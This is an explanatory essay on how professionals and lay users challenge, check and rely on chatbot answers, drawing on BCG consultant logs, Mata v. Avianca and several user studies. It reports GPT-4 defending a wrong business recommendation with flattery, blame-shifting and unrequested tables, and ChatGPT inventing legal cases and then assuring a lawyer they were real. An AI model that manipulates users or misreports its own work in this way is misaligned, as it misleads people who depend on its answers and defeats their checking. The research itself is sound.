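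In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants could freely question a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of a set of hard questions, and they knew that it was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference to overall accuracy, but it helped when the model's own answer was wrong. Having one model argue both sides can apparently provide some of the benefit of an opposing adviser, at least when there is an error to find.

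Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who questioned a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that cross-examination contributed to this success. But Recchia and colleagues found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. Perhaps they kept asking because those questions were harder. Still, people may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew and otherwise accepting what the model told them, which an expert can do without challenging the chatbot.

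The judges' lack of knowledge is the main reason to hope that experts would do better. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges were competitive debaters, so they were skilled in argument, but they had no idea what the story contained, and people defending wrong answers fooled them 40% of the time. The pharmacist has a fair idea of what the evidence on methotrexate ought to contain. She can ask specifically about kidney function, or about case reports at low doses, and a vague reply to such a question should lower her confidence more than a vague reply to "Is there anything else?" In a few of the 2023 sessions, careful questioning did bring out the decisive passage. The pharmacist can also read the document herself, which the rules forbade those judges to do.

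## Records of professionals disputing a chatbot's answers at work

In 2023, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer to consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consulting firm. They were better able to check it than the judges who questioned a lone adviser, because they were working in their own field and had all the documents, while the judges could not open the story their adviser quoted from. A log of the consultants' chats records what they typed when they doubted the answer.

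### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment with 758 consultants that the chats come from. Most of the consultants were junior staff with a few years' experience. According to BCG, taking part counted towards their annual bonuses and the firm told managers who the top fifth were, so they had good reason to try hard.

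About half of the consultants worked on a case about Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had up to an hour to write a short recommendation on which brand the chief executive should invest in to increase revenue, using a spreadsheet of each brand's results and notes from interviews with executives. The designers made the case complex enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 after half an hour of training. The results below come from Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the article.

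| Group | Recommended the right brand |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 after training | 60.0% |

An average of about 65% of consultants in the two GPT-4 groups answered correctly, 19 percentage points below the 84.5% in the group without AI. BCG's figure of 23% is this gap divided by 84.5%. So out of every 100 consultants, GPT-4 led about 19 to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right. Most of the others still reached the right answer despite the bad advice.

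The trained group did worst, even though the training included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a caution against relying on it heavily for this kind of problem. BCG suspects the training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. The doctors in Pakistan, who had taken a much longer course, also accepted flawed advice.

Many of the consultants told BCG that they had found GPT-4's rationale very convincing. Their notes may also have convinced readers. According to Business Data Solutions, graders rated recommendations written with GPT-4 as more coherent than those written without it, even when the recommendations named the wrong brand. A manager who read only the finished note would have had fewer signs of a mistake than the consultant did.

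Skill gave the consultants limited protection. All of them had first solved a similar case without AI, and performance fell by 17% with GPT-4 even among those who had done best on that case.

The remaining consultants invented and marketed a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4 well. Those who used it scored 40% higher than those who didn't, but the more they changed its draft, the lower their final text tended to rank. This doesn't prove that editing lowered the rankings, because weaker writers may have edited more. BCG concludes that people mistrust the technology on tasks it does well and trust it too much on tasks it does badly, the same two mistakes that clinicians made.

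### How many consultants challenged GPT-4

Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues went back to the logs of the Kleding case for a working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Accounts of the paper give different sample sizes. Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244 consultants. *Is AI persuasion bombing you*, an article by the training company Skills4Good AI, also gives 244 and reports 132 attempts to validate GPT-4's answers.

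These numbers are consistent if 244 consultants used GPT-4 on the case and 72 of them made a total of 132 attempts to validate its answers. The experiment assigned 373 people to the case in three groups, two of which used GPT-4, so those two should contain about 249 people, close to 244. Walsh also describes the 72 as the consultants "who attempted to validate" the output.

The 4,339 prompts probably come from all 244 consultants, an average of 18 each, although Walsh's wording suggests that they came from the 72. That would be an average of 60 each, or one a minute for an hour in which the consultants also had to read the documents and write the recommendation.

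On this reading, about 30% of the consultants challenged GPT-4, making fewer than two attempts each, and about 3% of all prompts were challenges. The consultants were ambitious professionals working on a problem in their own field, and the chatbot's first answer was wrong.

Most consultants who avoided GPT-4's mistake did so without a recorded challenge. If 65% of the 244 recommended the right brand, that is about 160 people. Even if all 72 challengers were among them, that leaves nearly 90 others. Some may have prompted GPT-4 in a way that led it to the right brand. Others may have read the interviews and spreadsheet, reached their own view and ignored the chatbot. A chat log doesn't record that kind of disagreement, so it understates how much checking people did.

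### What GPT-4 wrote back

The consultants challenged GPT-4 by checking its facts, pointing out inconsistencies, or disagreeing and proposing an alternative, according to State of AI, a website on business uses of AI that summarized the working paper.

GPT-4 rarely answered with a plain correction. In the typical progression Walsh describes, it first added statistics and analysis that supported its original recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, praised the consultant and assured them it had worked carefully, but kept the recommendation. When challenged again, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendliness.

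Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". They identified 14 tactics and sorted them into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- **Credibility.** GPT-4 laid out its calculations, apologised for errors while treating them as minor, or shifted the blame. One reply apologised for "the confusion" and then told the consultant that he or she had not supplied any financial data.
- **Logic.** It added comparisons, precise-looking figures and tables that nobody had requested. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, warns that this volume of material could overwhelm people and lead them to override their expert judgement.
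- **Emotion.** It repeated the consultant's own phrases, wrote of what "we" had found and praised the consultant's eye for detail.

As in the tests of disputed answers, the chatbot's apologies are easy to misread, especially when they come with a real correction. A consultant who points out a wrong growth rate might get a corrected figure but the same brand recommendation. She then needs to ask whether the recommendation still follows from the new figure.

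GPT-4's persistence in defending its answers seems to contradict the tests in which chatbots abandoned right answers under mild pressure. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), for instance, the closely related GPT-4o kept its right answer in only 27% of cases after three rounds of misleading persuasion. Different kinds of challenge may explain part of the difference. Those tests pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify what it had written. A request for justification calls for arguments in favour of the recommendation, and GPT-4 supplied them. A recommendation of several paragraphs also leaves more room for small concessions than a multiple-choice answer does.

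### Whether challenging backfired

The study's evidence does not support the claim that challenging a chatbot makes matters worse, though some accounts of the study say so. State of AI, for example, tells companies that the reviewers who challenge a chatbot hardest are the most likely to accept its original output.

The logs show what GPT-4 wrote after a challenge, but not what the same consultants would have decided without challenging it, because the researchers did not randomly bar anyone from replying. Comparing the 72 consultants who challenged GPT-4 with the other 172 wouldn't isolate the effect of challenging it either. People challenge answers they already doubt, and that doubt may come from having read the documents well or from being confused by them.

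A fair test would show every consultant the same wrong recommendation with the same arguments, let only half of them reply, and compare how many in each half chose the wrong brand. Jones and colleagues came closest by comparing conversations with hints, but the hints contained no arguments.

It is also unclear how much a consultant could have learned from GPT-4's persistence. The designers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the logs contain little evidence of how it defends a right recommendation. The extra tables and flattery would be a useful warning sign only if GPT-4 produced fewer of them when it was right, but a good adviser should also offer more evidence when challenged on a right answer.

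Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, similarly argues that LLMs imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer, so users should expect a spirited defence (Downes, 2026). He calls both the classical account of rhetoric and the choice of a 2023 model dated, and he doubts that the case has a correct answer. He writes that a business student might equally defend her approach against a professor's judgement, especially if the professor dismissed her reply as "persuasion bombing".

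His doubt about the correct answer is the weakest of these objections. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants independently chose the brand that the designers considered right, which would be unlikely if the case were a matter of taste. His objection to the model's age is harder to answer. When users disputed arithmetic with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it usually redid the calculation, which GPT-4 seems to have seldom done for the consultants. But a business recommendation is harder to recompute than a sum, and a current model might still defend one much as GPT-4 did.

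Some experimental evidence suggests that arguing back protects people from being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies and tried to talk participants out of their initial view, but some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

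If arguing back generally made people easier to persuade, the group that argued less should have changed their minds less, but it did not. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers varied what people believed about their partner rather than how much they argued, and that belief could have affected persuasion in other ways. Exercise times also have no right answer, so resisting persuasion isn't the same as good judgement. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that experts should keep their objections to themselves.

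### The researchers' remedies

Randazzo and colleagues want companies to train employees to recognise the persuasive tactics and have them check facts outside the chat. They also suggest prompting the model for neutral, academic replies instead of confident narratives. Walsh reports that they propose organisations use "judge agents", separate LLMs that criticise the first model's output and raise counterarguments while it is in use.

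The parent experiment gives some reason to doubt that the training would help. Consultants did worse when they were given half an hour of instruction on GPT-4's limits, and they could learn to spot flattery and still not know which brand to choose. They might even dismiss a sound argument because the chatbot had complimented them while making it.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other skilled persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts had chosen their issues, researched them beforehand and stood to earn £1,000 bonuses. After practising against the AI with a coaching tool, the experts could match it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The AI's advantage seems to have come from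 supplying a lot of information quickly, so asking a chatbot for a neutral tone would remove the apologies and praise but perhaps not the most persuasive part.

A dry, academic reply can contain just as much information, so consultants might gain more by asking for a short reply, such as the single figure that best supports the recommendation and its location in the spreadsheet. They would then have one claim to examine instead of several new tables. This is only a guess from research on political persuasion, because nobody asked the consultants to try it.

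The debate experiments give more support to judge agents, provided that the second model sees the first one's recommendation and the same documents.

### A lawyer who asked whether his cases were real

The BCG consultants disputed a judgement about a business, whereas a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT a question he could have answered in a law library. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The airline asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had brought it too late under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel.

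Steven Schwartz, who prepared Mata's reply, had practised law for more than 30 years, but mainly in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. The judge's opinion of June 2023 quotes him as saying he had heard of a new site that he "falsely assumed was like a super search engine". He asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and then to provide supporting cases. It made some up, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed a brief that cited them.

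Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find several of the cases Mata's lawyers had cited. The judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, and they filed more text that ChatGPT had generated.

Screenshots in the court record show that Schwartz had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case", referring to a supposed decision involving China Southern Airlines. He also asked whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that they were real and that he could find them in the main legal databases.

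That answer gave him almost no evidence that the case was real, because a chatbot that had just invented a case as a plausible continuation of his request was likely to say it existed, as it would for a genuine one. But anyone could look up the volume and page number in the reference for Varghese, and they belong to another case.

Schwartz did have better evidence, since he told the judge that he had looked for Varghese and could not find it. He supposed that the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and said that he "just never thought it could be made up". He was treating ChatGPT as a search engine, which can return a bad document but doesn't normally return one that doesn't exist, so the failed search seemed to show only that the case was obscure.

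The judge fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm $5,000. He criticised the lawyers for filing the opinions and for continuing to stand by them after the court had questioned whether they existed.

Other lawyers have since made similar mistakes despite more elaborate precautions. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft, then checked the result for errors with other AI programs.

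Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing daily. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, and the database leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and check properly. The database therefore shows that the problem continued after the models of 2023, but not how often a chatbot gives a false assurance to a lawyer who questions it.

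### Looking for faults and trusting the chatbot more

People who set out to find a chatbot's faults should be harder to reassure than Schwartz, who wanted his cases to be real. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. The participants held 551 conversations with it, mostly on topics from their everyday use, and flagged any problems they noticed.

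The professionals often failed to find the problems they had expected. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found problems. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

A person who has searched well and found nothing can reasonably become somewhat more confident. But a person who overestimates her skill as an investigator will be far too reassured by an unsuccessful search.

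This can't explain why trust also rose among people who did find problems. Tolsdorf and colleagues think that participants judged the chatbot by how capable and useful it seemed, and treated its replies as deliberate and reasoned. A few impressive answers could then outweigh a flagged fault. Spending time with the chatbot might also have been enough to raise trust, since the study compared ratings before and after use. The study measured trust, not reliance, and its participants were lay people. A pharmacist testing a chatbot on drug interactions would know better where to look, but she too could be impressed by 20 good answers without having asked about the interaction it gets wrong.

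### How often people question answers in ordinary use

Experiments that ask people to look for faults, or that have an adviser disagree with them, will produce more challenges than everyday use. Jones and colleagues found explicit disagreement in 31% of their cases, but many of those conversations began with the adviser contradicting the participant. In the BCG logs, where nobody prompted the consultants to object, a similar share of them challenged GPT-4, but in only about one prompt in 33.

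Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from January 2026, including how often users questioned its reasoning. Users were 5.6 times as likely to do so in conversations where they built on and refined earlier replies as in those where they accepted the first reply and moved on. When Claude produced a finished item, such as a document or software, users were about three percentage points less likely to question its reasoning than in other conversations.

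That difference is small, and people may test a document or program after leaving the chat, where Anthropic can't see them do it. But if the difference reflects how much people scrutinise the work, they scrutinise finished documents less, even though documents like the consultants' notes to the chief executive are what a professional is most likely to pass on to someone else.

Logs like these show how often users challenge a chatbot's answers, but not whether the challenges were needed. A user who accepts a correct answer without comment has relied on it appropriately, so a falling rate of challenges could mean either that users have become complacent or that models make fewer mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to judge the chatbot's answers as well as the users' replies, which is easier for a single business case than for thousands of conversations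 on different subjects.

Tomaino's pilot studies suggest that people might stay silent when they disagree with a chatbot partly because they see little point in arguing with it. Participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many explained that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was programmed in. GPT-4's replies to the consultants would have confirmed the belief that AI is hard to persuade, but many chatbots change their answers readily, sometimes when they shouldn't. An objection can also help the user even if the chatbot keeps its answer, because the reply may contain a figure or a step that she can recognise as wrong.

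## When users check answers outside the conversation

A user who doubts a figure in a chatbot's reply can also leave the conversation and look it up. This check takes seconds to start and doesn't depend on how the chatbot handles objections. Participants can't make it in experiments that give them either a chatbot or a search engine, but Yazan and colleagues gave people both and recorded which pages they opened.

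### Who checks

The study's 199 participants, all recruited online, answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant diversity. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, including links to its sources. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. They could write to the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

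Most people checked either every answer or none. For all six questions, 82 people used ordinary websites, while 63 used them for none and 54 for only some. Yet when asked how they had decided, 115 described checking only in certain circumstances, often when an answer sounded wrong.

Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people visited a website, so their instinct for which answers to check didn't seem to work. If that pattern holds, a person who checks half of a chatbot's answers will look up only about half of its errors.

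Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more visited websites far less often and were more likely to write to the chatbot instead. Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the six questions, although they treat it as something people had before the study. By then, people who had looked things up would probably have found some of the three errors, so checking could have partly caused their low trust.

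People who said they knew more about AI checked no more often than others, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Perhaps they were more critical of what they found.

### Whether the checks helped

People who consulted another AI, such as a second chatbot or the AI summary in a search engine, got more answers right. The number of ordinary websites people visited made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with other AI tools could be an alternative to web search, but their data support this only weakly.

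People who consulted other AIs more often were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual. People who habitually use several AIs may therefore simply be better at this kind of task. The association was clear only when the chatbot's answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the estimate was too small to distinguish from zero. Consulting a second AI may have helped people trust right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones, as one would expect if models tend to make the same mistakes.

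The researchers deliberately wrote questions on which sources conflict, and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results. So anyone who searched was quite likely to find a page that supported the wrong answer, and the researchers believe that many people treated one such page as enough. The pharmacist would check an interaction database rather than the first few search results, so her checks should be more reliable than these were.

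Still, searching can mislead people even without a chatbot. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which looking up false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

People were more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. This is one of the few findings that link questioning a chatbot to better answers from the same person. The effect was modest and reached significance only when the analysis combined right and wrong answers. Messages of every kind were included, so a request for more detail was counted the same as an objection. The chatbot could search the web before replying, so a follow-up may have helped by triggering a new search.

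### A friendly tone

Half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis but gave the same facts as the neutral version. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. But the two estimates are similar: warmth raised the odds of agreement about 2.1 times for wrong answers and 1.9 times for right ones. The simplest reading is that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one.

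Only seven people mentioned the tone when they explained their decisions, and four of those held it against the chatbot.

### Doubts, explanations and sources

Two experiments led by Sunnie Kim (a different team from the one behind the brain-scan trial) tested features of the answer. In the first, from 2024, people answered medical questions with an AI search tool that sometimes expressed uncertainty. Yazan and colleagues report that people with the tool looked things up less often and were less accurate than people without AI. Those who searched the web agreed less blindly and did better. People relied on the tool less when it expressed doubt in the first person, which reduced over-reliance.

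*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false answers from chatbots, describes the second experiment, from 2025, which varied whether answers came with explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People also thought answers with explanations were better and asked fewer follow-up questions about them. Sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers.

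When an AI adviser explains its answer up front, an expert may not question it. A pharmacist might have asked how two drugs interact, but the question can seem settled if the first reply already includes a fluent explanation involving folate. If the reply cites a source, she can check the answer there.

Links to sources help only if users open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 Americans search answers on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Adding reference links made people trust AI answers more and made them more willing to share them. The increase was just as large when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Highlighting how sure the AI was of different parts of an answer lowered trust, even when the highlighting signalled high confidence. These results are ratings of trust, so they don't show how many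 wrong answers people would have acted on.

The two findings on sources are compatible if seeing a link makes an answer look well supported, while opening it can reveal that the answer is wrong. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the links mostly had the first effect. The chatbot always supplied them, but they made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited.

Chatbots increasingly ask users questions before answering, and this too can make users check less. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people evaluated an assistant's plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Each plan was supposed to meet three requirements, which stayed on the screen, but two of every three plans broke one. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

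Those people spent less time reading the plans (55 seconds, compared with 81) and felt that the assistant understood them better. They accepted 76% of the correct plans without changes, compared with 61% in the other group, but they also accepted 52% of the flawed plans, compared with 39%. They were most likely to accept a flawed plan when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about. For instance, one plan respected a person's wish to install the lock themselves but had it arrive after the deadline.

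The groups did not differ detectably in their general trust in the assistant. People seem to have felt that the assistant had dealt with the topic, which is a natural conclusion when a human adviser asks questions about it. A chatbot that asks the pharmacist about her patient's dose and kidney function could give her the same impression, whether or not it uses her answers correctly.

### Experts who accept too little

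Knowing the subject should help people decide which answers need checking. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players, who competed in nine teams on questions written to be hard for both people and AI. In one part of the contest, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The AI teammates used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

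The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, so the teams did much better than they would have by deferring to one AI. Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, though both were rare. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a right one from an AI, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

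The 1.7% figure would be higher under the usual definition of over-reliance, which is the share of wrong advice that people accept. In about half of the decisions, the team had no answer or had little confidence in its answer. It then took an AI's answer 96% of the time, and the AI was right in 73% of those cases. The AI was wrong in the other 27%, but Gor and colleagues did not count these as over-reliance because the teams had no right answer to give up.

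Agreement from an AI misled these players most often. When one AI teammate repeated a team's own wrong answer, under-reliance rose from 3.9% to 64.5%. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a right one more than 10% of the time. An expert who asks a second chatbot to confirm what she already believes takes the same risk.

The players did improve with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. They were still drawn to explanations that quoted the question, although signs of clear reasoning were better evidence that an answer was right.

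Under-reliance was much more common among confident amateurs. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. After choosing an option, each person saw written advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could change their choice, but could not reply. One group received advice on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two.

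The researchers call 115 of these people experts, meaning only that they rated their own financial skills in the top 30% of the sample.

| Advice accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The difference among self-rated experts seems to arise because those who always received advice became less likely to accept it. When their first choice was wrong, their acceptance rate fell from 57% to 41%, while the rate in the other group went from 61% to 67%. The fall was not quite statistically significant, but the final gap between the two groups was.

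Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. Self-rated experts found the tasks less demanding when the AI sometimes stayed silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. Another possible cause is that when the AI always gave advice, it sometimes recommended swapping a good choice for an equally good one. But people whose choices it had disagreed with more often did not become less receptive, which counts against that explanation.

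The advice was never wrong, so the experiment could only measure whether experts relied on it too little. Experts who become more receptive to advice might also accept more bad advice. A real chatbot could reduce that risk by declining to answer when it was likely to be wrong, but in the experiment the researchers chose at random which decisions came without advice.

Feeling knowledgeable had a different effect in the browsing study. People who said they were familiar with a question's topic agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often than others did. One difference is that the finance participants committed to a choice before they saw any advice, whereas the browsing participants saw the chatbot's answer from the start, and a plausible answer may make a topic feel familiar.

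### Judging before seeing the answer

If seeing an answer first distorts people's judgement, they could decide on their own answer before looking. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompts to deliberate reduced over-reliance, though people liked these prompts less. The quiz teams always gave their own answer first and kept 98% of their correct answers, but there was no comparison group of teams that saw an answer before giving their own.

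Committing to an answer first doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. The students whom GPT-4.5 talked out of right answers had also answered first. It can also make good advice harder to accept. In the trial with a specially designed version of GPT-4, doctors who answered first did worse than those who saw the chatbot's view first. Answering first takes time on every question, and it helps most when the adviser is often wrong and the user is often right.

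*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people are drawn to an answer they can see. The study used 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, covering subjects from science to spotting deceptive AI assistants. Some people answered unaided. Others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. A third group answered only parts of each question.

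| Share of answers that were right | Unaided | Saw two suggested answers | Answered parts of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

People who saw suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they were only about 1.3 times as likely to follow correct advice as wrong advice. This was much like the students and the judges who questioned a single adviser. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

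Yet on the questions the model got wrong, they were no less accurate than people working alone. The participants were lay people, who got four out of five of these very hard questions wrong even without help. An expert who would have answered correctly alone could lose more accuracy if drawn to the model's wrong answers in the same way.

### Splitting the task into parts

For the third group, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in, passed the rest to a person, and then combined the answers. Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that this improved people's accuracy. Overall accuracy, however, fell slightly, from 28.4% to 26.3%.

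The effect on accuracy varied widely by task. Accuracy rose from 35% to 54% on questions about long texts and from 32% to 49% on questions that required web searches. But it fell from 36% to 17% on graduate-level science questions, and to zero on the deception questions, which were about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. If the assistant had been giving gardening tips, the model wrote smaller questions about gardening, and nobody considered whether the assistant's behavior was suspicious. Without the deception questions, splitting would have raised average accuracy from about 25% to 31%.

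Splitting a question therefore helps when the parts can be checked separately and together cover the whole question. The pharmacist could split it herself, for example by looking up how each drug affects folate, how the kidneys clear methotrexate and what the leaflet says about low doses. This would keep the model from leaving out the part that matters, but she would have to make three checks instead of one.

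### Making checks cheaper

The easiest remedy is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, but it seems to do very little. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a warning made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. More specific information looks more promising. In another study they review, describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors on three tasks. An expert can use such a description to choose which answers to check.

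Blanchard and colleagues review features of answers and find more reliable effects among those that make checking easier, such as sources. A rough calculation shows how much the time per check matters. Suppose one in ten of a chatbot's answers is wrong, and the pharmacist can't tell which. She will need to check about 30 answers to find three errors, which takes about five hours if each check takes ten minutes. If a link takes her straight to the relevant line of the leaflet and each check takes two minutes, she will need about one hour.

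The check has to lead to evidence, not just another explanation. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people judged factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. Those who used the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but their accuracy fell when ChatGPT was wrong.

Most people may not bother to check a source even when it is easy to open. Before their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot in which 21 people each evaluated one plan that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its own source. Six people caught the broken requirement, and only one caught the contradiction. If a chatbot quoted the relevant line of the source beside each claim, users wouldn't have to open the source to see it, but none of these studies tested that.
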